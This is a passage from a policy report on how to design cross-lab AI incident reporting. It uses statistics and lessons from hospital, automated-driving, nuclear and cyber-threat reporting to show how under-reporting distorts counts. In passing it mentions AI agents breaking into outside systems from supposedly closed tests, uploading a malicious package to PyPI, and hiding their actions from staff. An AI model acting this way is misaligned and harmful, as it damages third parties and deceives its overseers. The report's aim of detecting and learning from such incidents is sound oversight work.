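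In June 2010, England made it compulsory for hospitals to report deaths linked to patient safety incidents, while reports of incidents that caused moderate, low or no harm stayed voluntary. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* compares the quarter in which the rule changed with the same quarter two years later. Reported deaths rose by 30 per cent, from 698 to 912, while all incident reports rose by 17 per cent. These figures can't show whether hospitals reported a larger share of deaths or more patients died. Busier hospitals and a greater willingness to report may have raised reports of all kinds by 17 per cent, with the new rule accounting for the rest of the rise in deaths.

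AI disclosures in 2026 have a similar problem. Anthropic's July search of its old test records found break-ins from as far back as April, so if a host plotted incidents by disclosure date, the graph would show a sudden jump in July. Plotting them by incident date would remove that error but leave another. Labs delete old logs, so a search finds a larger share of recent incidents than of older ones, and the graph would slope upwards even if the rate of incidents hadn't changed.

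Report counts can also mislead when exposure grows. If a lab triples its agent-hours and halves its incident rate per agent-hour, and staff report the same share of incidents as before, its reports will rise by half.

### What silence means

When a lab files no reports at all, the reporting probability matters even more. Assume that incidents follow a Poisson process, which means that they happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If a lab can expect five incidents in a year, and each has the same chance p of ending as a report, the chance of no reports is

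P(no reports) = e^(−5p)

If two labs are each expected to have five incidents, and the first reports each incident with a probability of 0.2, the host expects one report from it and has about a 37 per cent chance of receiving none. If the second lab's reporting probability is 0.9, the host expects 4.5 reports and has about a 1 per cent chance of receiving none. A lack of reports would therefore be good evidence that the second lab had fewer incidents than expected, but only weak evidence that the first did.

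Real incidents are often not independent. If a lab has five incidents from one faulty test environment, its staff may either discover the fault and report all five, or miss it and report none. If they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the fault, there is an 80 per cent chance that the lab reports none of the five.

English family doctors report very few incidents, although their regulator advises them to report all incidents, including near misses, to a national database. According to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*, the database recorded only 8,383 incidents from general practice in the year to September 2017, or about one per practice. If all practices were identical and reports arrived at random, about 37 per cent of practices would file nothing in a year. Staff in a London interview study said they didn't have enough time to report and described few benefits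 from doing so. A patient would therefore learn almost nothing about a practice's safety from its lack of reports.

### When the missing reports are the important ones

If members leave out reports at random, the pool is smaller than it should be, but the mix of incidents stays about right. Leaving out particular kinds of incident also distorts the mix. In the example below, members have 100 incidents and report half of them in both cases.

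| | Minor | Severe | Total | Share severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Members report a random half | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Members report 60% of minor incidents and 10% of severe ones | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

If a host knew that half the reports were missing, it might double every count. In the random case, this gives the right totals. In the selective case, it gives 96 minor incidents and 4 severe ones, so the host would still miss 16 of the 20 severe incidents while believing it had corrected the problem.

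Even severe incidents can go unreported. In the inspectors' 2012 study of American hospitals, reporting systems captured only two of the 18 most serious harm events, which led to permanent disability or death, according to DOTmed. That is about 11 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of all harm events, but the numbers are too small to show that staff reported severe events less often than others. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) adds that staff had reported none of the sample's "never events", which are errors that should never happen, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

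The 2025 follow-up study had a similar result. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures, and teaching hospitals missed more events than other hospitals, perhaps because they provide more complex care. Anyone who used these records to compare safety would therefore underestimate the risk of surgery and of care at teaching hospitals.

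Embarrassing events can also go missing because reporting them hurts the organization that reports them. A nursing home's rating, for example, depends partly on the falls it reports, so it has a reason to leave some out. An AI lab might readily report that a contractor had misconfigured a test environment, but be reluctant to report that its newest model had hidden its actions from staff. If every lab did this, the pooled reports would make contractors appear to cause most incidents, and labs might spend money on improving contracts when they needed to improve how their models behave.

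New kinds of failure are also easy to miss, because there is no alarm, category or habit of reporting for them. Anthropic's July review, for example, did not find the false police tip. Missing these failures is especially harmful because the first report of a new kind could let other labs prevent it, whereas another report of a familiar fault adds little to what they know.

Selection can also make the typical incident look worse than it is. Some severe incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, become public whatever the lab does, so a pool may hold nearly all the spectacular cases and few of the less noticeable ones. A host therefore can't assume which way its pool is biased.

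### One failure under several labels

A failure can also go unnoticed even when every lab reports it. Suppose a pool has six categories, each averaging 10 reports a quarter. Agents at six labs then start logging in to servers with passwords they find in old folders, and each lab reports two cases.

If all the labs filed these cases as "credential misuse", that category would have about 22 reports instead of 10. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one quarter in a thousand, so the host's staff would probably investigate. But the labs might split the cases among six labels: "credential misuse", "security breach", "test set-up error", "reward hacking", "privacy violation" and "tool failure". Each category would have about 12 reports, and chance alone would produce 12 or more in roughly 30 per cent of quarters, so nobody would have a reason to look more closely, even though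 the pool held reports of all 12 cases.

An overly broad category causes the opposite mistake. If the host put all six kinds of event under "security", it might see a surge and look for a common cause that doesn't exist. Sidhu and colleagues argue that analysing a whole population of incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

Agreeing on a shared definition of a reportable event can take a long time. TechTarget quotes the health department's inspectors as saying that an event reportable at one hospital "may not be considered reportable in another", which makes it hard to measure harm across hospitals. In 2012 the inspectors recommended a national list of reportable events. Thirteen years later, in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, they were still asking federal agencies to align their definitions and create a taxonomy of patient harm.

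Wrong severity grades also distort the picture. At Ninewells Hospital in Scotland, staff reported 3,142 surgical incidents between 2004 and 2009 and gave 81 of them the top grade, red. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* found that 19 of the 81 did not meet the criteria for red, and that 31 lacked vital information. Removing the 19 would cut the count of serious incidents by almost a quarter. However, if just 1 per cent of the other 3,061 incidents should have been red, correcting their grades would add about 31. The true number of serious incidents could therefore be lower or higher than the hospital's count.

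### A test on English hospitals

England's reporting system is large enough to test whether report counts track safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined 5.88 million reports that 148 hospital trusts sent to the National Reporting and Learning System between 2003 and 2013. A trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals.

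For 2011, they compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other measures of its safety and with a survey of its staff. The median trust filed 5.87. The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The p-value is the chance of finding a correlation at least that strong if the two measures were unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
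|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' risk | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' overall rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Litigation claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff said the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 | Below 0.01 |
| Staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

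The reporting rate had no detectable relationship with death rates, patients' ratings or whether staff had seen incidents. It was weakly related to whether staff reported what they saw and whether they felt safe doing so. The paper's abstract also describes the link with litigation claims as significant, but the correlation in the table could easily be due to chance. Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

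The counts may still contain some information about safety despite this result. Unsafe hospitals have more incidents to report, but safe hospitals may be more willing to report them, and the two effects could cancel out. The adjusted death rate is also a poor guide to how many deaths doctors could have prevented. When the researchers looked only at reports of harm, trusts with more litigation claims per bed did report more. This suggests that a count of serious events could be more informative than a total that includes near misses, and the researchers recommend studying this further.

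Under-reporting was probably severe. Howell and colleagues cite a 2007 study of patients' case notes, which found that the system picked up only about 5 per cent of the errors that harmed patients. A hospital that went from reporting 5 per cent of these errors to reporting 10 per cent would double its count, even if its care stayed the same.

The kinds of incident in the pool also depended on who filed the reports. The odds that a report concerned a death were about three times as high if a clinician filed it, although only 16 per cent of reports recorded the reporter's job. Reports from pharmacies, where staff routinely check prescriptions for mistakes, were especially likely to describe events that caused no harm. Similarly, an AI lab may seem to have mostly break-ins if its security team files the reports, or mostly deleted files if customer support does.

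English regulators have used incident reporting rates to judge how safe hospitals are, which suggests that fewer reports are better, but they also treat a readiness to report as a sign of safety, which suggests that more are better. If an AI scheme published the number of reports from each member lab, customers would not know whether a high count meant that a lab was less safe or more willing to report.

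### Why exposure figures matter

Howell and colleagues could at least divide reports by admissions. Older American studies of medical errors often had no such denominator, as ENTtoday's *Few Medial Errors Are Reported* (2012) points out. If one hospital has 1,000 reports in a month and another has 50, the difference could come from their size, safety or reporting.

Most AI schemes can't yet turn incident counts into rates, because labs seldom publish how much their agents do. Even when the number of runs is published, the resulting rates can be hard to compare. In figures from 2026, Anthropic's review found about one bad run in 23,500, while agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real targets in about one run in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but the tests used different tasks and models. Many of Anthropic's runs presumably also gave agents no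 internet access, so they could not have led to a break-in. A fair comparison would count only runs in which an agent could have reached an outside system.

Hospitals have the same difficulty. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* surveyed 603 Japanese hospitals and found an average of 4.05 reports per bed per year (standard deviation 3.52). Hospitals with critical care centres filed 4.86 reports per bed, compared with 3.91 at those without. These rates don't show whether patients at hospitals with critical care centres are at greater risk or staff there report more readily.

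Labs have understandable reasons to keep exposure figures private. Agent-hours could reveal how many customers a lab has, how much computing power it can afford, and how heavily it is testing an unreleased model. A host could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the resulting rates, or ask labs for a range. Even a range of 1 to 2 million agent-hours would narrow the uncertainty in a lab's incident rate to a factor of two.

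Labs could also make their rates look better by adding easy work. A lab with 20 incidents in 1 million agent-hours could halve its rate by running another million hours of harmless text formatting. The host would need separate figures for different activities, such as security tests, coding work and customer service. It would also have to choose the unit carefully, because if agents become twice as fast, incidents per hour may double while incidents per task stay the same.

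### What an incomplete pool can still do

Some uses of pooled reports don't depend on counting incidents. A single well-documented report shows that a failure can happen. If one lab reports that its agent escaped through a particular network setting, other labs can check that setting the same day, even if the pool holds only 5 per cent of such cases.

A detailed report can also show how an incident happened and suggest a fix. *Analysis of paediatric long-term ventilation incidents in the community* used voluntary reports about children who need machines to help them breathe at home. The researchers aimed to describe what went wrong and why, and to recommend safer care. They could do this without knowing how many incidents went unreported. Howell and colleagues likewise suspect that the English reports are valuable mainly for their written descriptions, which can help explain why incidents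 happen.

Governments can also learn from single cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reporting system partly because existing regulators may already have the power to deal with the problems the system uncovers. One incident that no agency has the power to investigate is enough to reveal a gap in the law.

Ten reports of incidents caused by leftover passwords and two of incidents caused by faulty monitors show that both causes are real, but not which is more common, because leftover passwords may be easier to notice. Collecting useful reports also doesn't guarantee improvement. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that the English system had collected more than 4 million reports, yet there was little evidence that care had become safer.

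### Uses that need nearly all the reports

Other uses depend on how many incidents happened, or on how the numbers compare.

| Use | What it requires | Likely error if reports are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rates | Known exposure and nearly complete reports | Rates are too low |
| Rankings of labs | The same reporting probability at every lab | Open labs look dangerous |
| Trends | The same reporting probability every year | Better reporting looks like rising risk |
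| Insurance prices | Nearly complete records of costly incidents | Careful labs pay too much |
| Claims that risk is low | A high reporting probability | Silence looks like safety |

In principle, rankings and trends don't need complete data. If every lab reported exactly 30 per cent of its incidents every year, the host could compare labs and years fairly, provided that it knew their exposure and knew that the percentages were equal. Differences in reporting matter much less when the data is nearly complete. If every lab reports between 90 and 100 per cent of its incidents, these differences can distort a comparison by at most about 11 per cent. If labs report between 20 and 80 per cent, the distortion can reach a factor of four. Estimating the number of missing reports can narrow that range, but only if the host has some other source of information.

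Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data. Lab A filed 32 reports and Lab B filed 20, so an insurer that relied on these counts would charge Lab A 60 per cent more than Lab B. If the average incident cost the same at both labs, the insurer should charge Lab A 60 per cent less. It would eventually learn this from its own claims, because a lab has to describe its losses to be compensated. But claims would reveal little about near misses, or about rare disasters that have not happened yet.

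Claims that risk is low need the most complete data. Suppose a lab announces that its agents worked for 1 million hours with no reported serious incidents. Under the Poisson assumption, this implies with 95 per cent confidence that the average is at most about three reports per million hours. If the lab reports 90 per cent of its serious incidents, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 3.3 incidents per million hours. If it reports 20 per cent, that limit rises to 15. If nobody knows the reporting probability, the lack of reports sets no upper limit on the true rate.

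## What reporting networks in other industries have found

Car companies, nuclear operators and government agencies have reported incidents to shared schemes for years, and regulators and auditors have documented some of what is missing from them. In all three fields organisations file the reports, whereas in NASA's aviation reporting system pilots and controllers do. Automated driving is the closest parallel to AI labs, because the systems are AI and the reporting companies are rivals.

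### Which companies have to report crashes

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered a list of companies to report certain crashes. The order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, such as a robotaxi that operates only in one city. "Level 2" driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to keep watching the road.

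NHTSA's crash-reporting order named 106 companies by May 2026, according to the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the collection of reports. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash on a public road if the vehicle's driving automation system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA can seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Because participation is mandatory, the order avoids the coverage problem of the voluntary AI schemes, although a new company doesn't have to report until NHTSA adds it to the list.

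The order also gives companies little discretion to decide that a crash doesn't count. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives information from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. NHTSA says it made its definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would make fewer subjective judgements. Two carmakers would therefore have much less room to disagree about a crash than the two imaginary AI labs had to disagree about "significant" unauthorised actions.

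Reporting under such a broad rule takes fairly little time. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours: one for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. At that rate, reporting the 300 or so failed break-ins that a broad rule might have added to Anthropic's reports would take about 600 hours, or a third of one employee's working year. However, a report on hundreds of agents breaking into another company would take much longer than a report on a minor car crash.

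### Gaps in the published crash data

NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. It has not published an estimate of how many reportable crashes are missing, but its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains why some would be.

Crash reports to NHTSA vary in completeness mainly because manufacturers differ in how much they can find out about crashes. Robotaxis carry many sensors and usually send their operators detailed data. Cars with Level 2 driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some can record or transmit very little. Their manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA therefore warns that a manufacturer with good data connections may report more crashes than one without them because it knows about more of them.

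AI labs differ in a similar way. A lab that runs its models on its own servers can search its logs for misbehaviour, while a lab that lets customers download a model has to wait for them to report problems.

Many reports also stay as sparse as they were when first filed. Companies have to pass on new information they receive, but they don't have to look for it. NHTSA expects companies to update only about 9 per cent of their Level 2 reports and 4 per cent of the urgent reports on automated driving systems. Some first reports are complete, but a low update rate could also mean that nobody asked further questions.

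Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA withholds these fields from the public until its chief counsel has ruled on the request. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all its crash descriptions, including those of at least 14 incidents involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas. NHTSA can still use the full reports to investigate defects. Tesla's competitors can see the month of a crash and what the car hit, but not how the software behaved.

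The order at least specified in advance which fields a company could try to withhold. It gave companies notice that NHTSA would publish the rest, because police reports and public crash databases generally contain the same kind of information. A cross-lab scheme could likewise agree on a list of fields that every member will see. The list should include the description of what the agent did, perhaps with passwords and attack code removed, because other labs need that description most.

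Reports of the same crash can be hard to match, because the vehicle's manufacturer and the company operating it may each file several versions. NHTSA gives every incident an identifier so that readers can group the reports, but warns that this can fail when a field such as the vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Companies have also reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records. AI labs will probably struggle with categories such as "loss of control", given that companies have mislabeled two categories defined in a published technical standard.

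The data also contain no mileage. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile from the reports alone. When people commented on the order in 2026, NHTSA declined to require mileage. It describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a programme for comparing technologies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

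That choice is defensible, because a handful of similar crashes can be enough to open an investigation, whatever the total distance driven. But NHTSA also publishes charts and data files that name each company, and readers will compare the totals. A host that collects reports only as warnings should think carefully before publishing them in a form that looks like a ranking.

### The change of thresholds in 2025

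NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, changed what companies report and how often. The table combines NHTSA's description with that of OMB.report, a site that republishes documents from federal paperwork reviews.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of automated driving systems | All | Severe crashes, and property damage that meets one of three tests |
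| First report of a severe crash | Within one or five days | Within five days |
| Month without any reportable crash | A report confirming that there was nothing to report | No report |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports it | Usually only one reports it |
| Updates | At set intervals, even without news | Only when there is new information |

A crash is severe if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For an automated driving system, a crash is also severe if a vehicle needs towing afterwards. A less serious crash is still reportable if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit something instead of being hit. The amendment mainly removes crashes in which another driver gently bumps into a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA had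 read thousands of reports by then and thought it seldom learned anything useful from such crashes.

NHTSA now estimates that reporting takes 19,208 hours a year, down 39 per cent from its previous estimate of 31,319. The agency attributes the reduction partly to the amendment and partly to better estimates and companies' growing experience.

NHTSA narrowed its crash reporting rule in June 2025, which made the data harder to interpret. A fall in reported robotaxi crashes after that date could result from safer driving or just from the narrower rule, so before comparing the two periods, an analyst would have to remove from the older data the minor crashes that the new rule excludes. NHTSA publishes reports from before the amendment separately, and it kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it could make trends hard to compare.

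Ending the monthly "nothing to report" filings may be the more harmful change. The regulator now can't distinguish a company with no crashes from one whose reporting software has broken. A monthly confirmation would require someone to sign off on the result, though it wouldn't necessarily expose the broken software. Ending duplicate reports has a similar drawback, because the regulator loses a way to check one company's account of a crash against another's.

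The advocacy group Consumer Reports complained that the new order dropped some reports that companies used to file and did not meaningfully address under-reporting. NHTSA also rejected suggestions that it require reports of near misses, saying this would add to companies' work. It rejected independent verification of each report as well, saying this would delay the reports. NHTSA says it already checks police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

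### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting. Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, and many of the reports had arrived in a single batch (NHTSA, 2025). The rules required most of them within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

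NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists 123 reports that may have been late. The deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash, so NHTSA asked for that date in each case. In a revised version from October, it also asked how Tesla heard of the crashes. The sources Tesla had entered on its forms included a data privacy request, an employee's verbal notification and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. A company that learns of crashes in these ways has probably missed others, although the letters do not establish that.

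The October letter also includes a question about why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, and cites a newspaper article about it. Tesla reportedly blamed the crash on a drunk driver. Whether or not Tesla had to report it, the example shows why a host should check the news for incidents missing from its own files.

In its September letter, NHTSA said it had received allegations of unreported crashes that owners had raised in consumer claims, and told Tesla to list every reportable one. That list would have given NHTSA a direct count of one kind of missing report. In its October letter, NHTSA dropped this request and instead asked how Tesla handles such claims, particularly when Tesla's own data do not support the owner's account. A description of that procedure would not show how many crashes went unreported. It is unclear why NHTSA changed the request.

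Late reports matter because NHTSA uses crash reports to find defects. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opens a deeper investigation into whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, a Level 2 system, detects when glare or dust has obscured its cameras' view. At least one of the crashes that the investigation relies on is also on the list of possibly late reports. Tesla reported another, a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, almost seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software's detection of poor visibility. The timing could be a coincidence, and Tesla may not have known about the crash until shortly before reporting it. But Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified, so a delay of several months in learning from a crash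 can have serious consequences.

Tesla also told the investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Tesla's cars are relatively well connected, so a company with good data can still file incomplete reports if it can't search that data properly. The audit of the late reports was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends* (2026).

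### What Cruise left out

A report can also arrive on time but omit the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the September 2024 settlement with Cruise, the company filed its first report the day after the crash and a second on 11 October 2023. Both described the collision, but neither mentioned that the car had then moved again and dragged the pedestrian. Cruise first reported the dragging in an update on 3 November. The form had asked for details from after the crash, and NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

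Cruise had also given NHTSA a video of the whole incident before filing the first report. NHTSA says it had requested the video and discovered the omission by watching it. If the agency had relied on the written reports, it could have recorded a crash that another driver started and the Cruise car braked for but couldn't avoid. It would have missed that the car then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian.

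Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty. It also reviewed its earlier reports and added details to four, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Separately, it agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

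The settlement made Cruise report its mileage in each postcode every 90 days, along with the number of vehicles it ran and whether they had a safety driver. NHTSA has declined to ask all companies for such figures because of the extra work, but the settlement shows that it can define them precisely. A cross-lab scheme might ask for detailed exposure figures only from members whose reports have proved unreliable, though it would then lack the figures to compare those members with the rest.

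Both cases depended on evidence from outside the report form. NHTSA could compare crash dates with filing dates, demand internal records from Tesla, and watch Cruise's video. Members of a voluntary AI scheme would need to agree in advance that the host may ask for logs, because a lab that has left something out of a report is unlikely to volunteer them.

### Nuclear power and inspection by peers

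The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed the American nuclear industry the danger of not sharing incidents. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation had cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the mistake did no serious harm. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse elsewhere, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. When a valve stuck open in their reactor, which was built by the same manufacturer, they also cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted.

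Somebody had noticed and understood the first incident, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it, so a better alarm or a lower reporting threshold would not have helped. OpenAI had a similar problem internally in 2026, when one team saw its agents on the internet weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

American nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Both circulate incident reports among plants and send teams to inspect the plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency jointly run a third network, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which works between countries.

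Reports in the international system normally come from a national coordinator, often at the country's nuclear regulator, who selects incidents with lessons for other countries. Nobody can fine a country for sending too few reports. Selecting incidents keeps the collection small enough to read, but two countries with the same reactors and the same incidents could send very different numbers of reports, so the number a country sends is a poor measure of how safe its plants are. An AI scheme in which members were asked to submit only "instructive" incidents would have the same weakness.

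INPO and WANO supplement reports with plant visits by review teams that include experienced staff from other operators. The teams watch people work and read the plant's records. A reviewer who runs a similar plant may recognise a problem that the local staff have stopped noticing, and can ask why nobody reported it. The visits can uncover omissions that no reporting form can prevent, because the plant's managers don't control everything the reviewers see.

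INPO also uses peer pressure. It rates each American plant and discusses the ratings with the heads of the companies that own the plants, so a chief executive with a badly run plant has to face the other chief executives. They care because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all their companies. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account.

Peer pressure doesn't always get a company to change. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant's management, but the management hadn't changed enough. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's judgement seems to have had more influence once a regulator had acted on the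 same problem.

Outsiders can't easily measure how complete the nuclear industry's reports are, because INPO and WANO keep their assessments of individual plants confidential. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with reviewers, but it means the public has to trust that the system works.

The nuclear industry has an agreed measure of exposure, which AI lacks. One of its standard indicators is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or about a year of running. An automatic shutdown is hard to hide and needs little interpretation, so plants can compare their rates fairly. A similar indicator for AI might be the number of times a lab's systems automatically cut off an agent per million runs, though a lab could lower this rate by making the cut-off less sensitive.

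Copying the inspections would be harder. American power companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they had little reason to hide their methods from one another. AI labs compete for the same customers and would probably not let a rival's engineers read their test logs. Independent reviewers could do this instead, as METR and Redwood Research did during their six days at OpenAI, but they would need to come regularly and choose for themselves what to examine.

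### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs a voluntary scheme called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). It started AIS in 2016 to exchange signs of cyberattacks in a form that computers can read, according to SANS Institute, a security training organisation. One of these signs, or "indicators", might be the address of a server that criminals use. Federal agencies and private organisations can both take part. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which provides the legal framework, makes this sharing voluntary, according to DOJ OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*.

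DHS OIG (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, found limited progress in the overall quality of the programme's information, although the number of federal participants rose by more than 15 per cent in 2019 and 2020 and the number of others by 13 per cent. An earlier audit had found the same problem and attributed it partly to the small number of participants that shared indicators themselves, a shortage of staff and delays with technical standards. Membership figures would not have shown how few participants contributed, because they also count organisations that only receive information.

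According to figures quoted in The Record, the next audit, in 2024, found that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent. The auditors gave a different explanation for each decline.

They attributed the fall in indicators to a "key federal agency" that had stopped sharing. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the reason they gave as "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from the agency's existing system to AIS. Under either of two assumptions, that agency supplied most of the indicators in 2020, although the pool had 304 participants. If every other participant went on sharing as much as before, the agency's share was 93 per cent. If the others' contributions shrank in line with the number of participants, to 44 per cent of the earlier level, its share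 was about 84 per cent.

However, one departure can't explain the loss of 169 participants. The auditors attributed that loss partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that produce data. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* treats this lack of outreach as the main cause of the programme's troubles. The decline may also have led more participants to leave, since they have less reason to stay connected to a pool that has lost most of its data.

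If a large AI lab left a scheme, reports might similarly fall by a third without agents becoming safer. A host should therefore publish totals with and without members that joined or left during the year.

CISA has made some improvements since. A follow-up audit covering 2023 and 2024 found that the agency had kept its sharing guidance up to date and classified indicators properly, according to HSToday's *OIG*. But the audit itself, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA still had no final plan for continuing AIS after the 2015 law expired.

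The auditors issued that warning on 26 September 2025, four days before the law was due to expire. The law protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims over the information they share. Congress let it lapse at the start of October, then revived it in November with a temporary extension. Because the protection is temporary, a company's lawyers have to consider whether it will still apply if somebody sues later over information the company has already shared. If Congress creates a safe harbour for AI incident reports, it should make clear that reports filed while the protection is in force stay protected after it expires.

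### Gaps that recur

The table compares the three fields. The nuclear column combines the industry's own bodies with the international reporting system.

| Gap | Automated driving | Nuclear power | Cyber threat sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter misses the event | Some cars send little data, and Tesla's data collection failed | Visiting reviewers may find it | Participants can share only attacks they detect |
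| The reporter chooses what to send | Limited, because even unverified claims count | Countries select instructive incidents | Sharing is voluntary |
| Others can't learn enough from the report | Companies redact descriptions, and Cruise left out the dragging | Confidentiality keeps lessons among participants | Auditors found little improvement in quality |
| Too few members contribute | The law compels named companies | Peers and insurers press American plants to improve | One agency's exit explains most of the lost indicators |
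| Counts can't become rates | Companies don't report mileage | Plants report operating hours | Indicators have no natural unit of exposure |

AI labs would face all of these gaps, and some would be worse. A scheme for frontier labs may have about six important members, compared with NHTSA's 106, so losing one could do as much damage as the agency's exit did to AIS. An AI scheme will also have to revise its definitions more often. NHTSA has kept its definition of a crash since 2021 because a crash looks much the same whatever software is driving. Incident rates would be harder to compare too. They can be calculated per mile for vehicles and per operating hour for reactors, but an agent-hour can cover anything from formatting text to attacking a server. The biggest difference may be in testing. NHTSA's order applies only to public roads, so a company doesn't have to report a crash on a closed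 test track. Most of the serious AI incidents disclosed in 2026 began in tests that labs believed were closed, and a scheme that exempted testing would have missed them.

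## How to find and measure missing reports

NHTSA learned what Cruise had left out of its crash reports by watching the company's video. Finding incidents that a lab never reported also requires evidence from outside the reports, preferably from a source the lab doesn't control. A host can compare this evidence with the pooled reports to find some of the missing incidents and estimate how many others neither source recorded.

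### Who else might know

Victims can serve as a second source, but they don't always notice incidents. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its own break-ins had noticed nothing.

Services that agents use on the way to a target may have better records. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Anthropic reports that PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. PyPI therefore had evidence of the attack before Anthropic did, though it may not have been able to tell that an AI was responsible.

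| Source | What it can see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Affected company | Intrusions, damage, unwanted messages | Intrusions that its security doesn't detect, and which model was responsible |
| Contractor that tests models | Transcripts and network traffic from its tests | Anything the lab runs itself |
| Government tester | The same, often for several labs' models | Training and internal use |
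| Cloud provider or software registry | Accounts, traffic and uploads | What the agent was trying to do |
| Whistleblower | Decisions not to report | Incidents that no employee noticed |
| Press | Cases that somebody is willing to talk about | Minor or technical cases |

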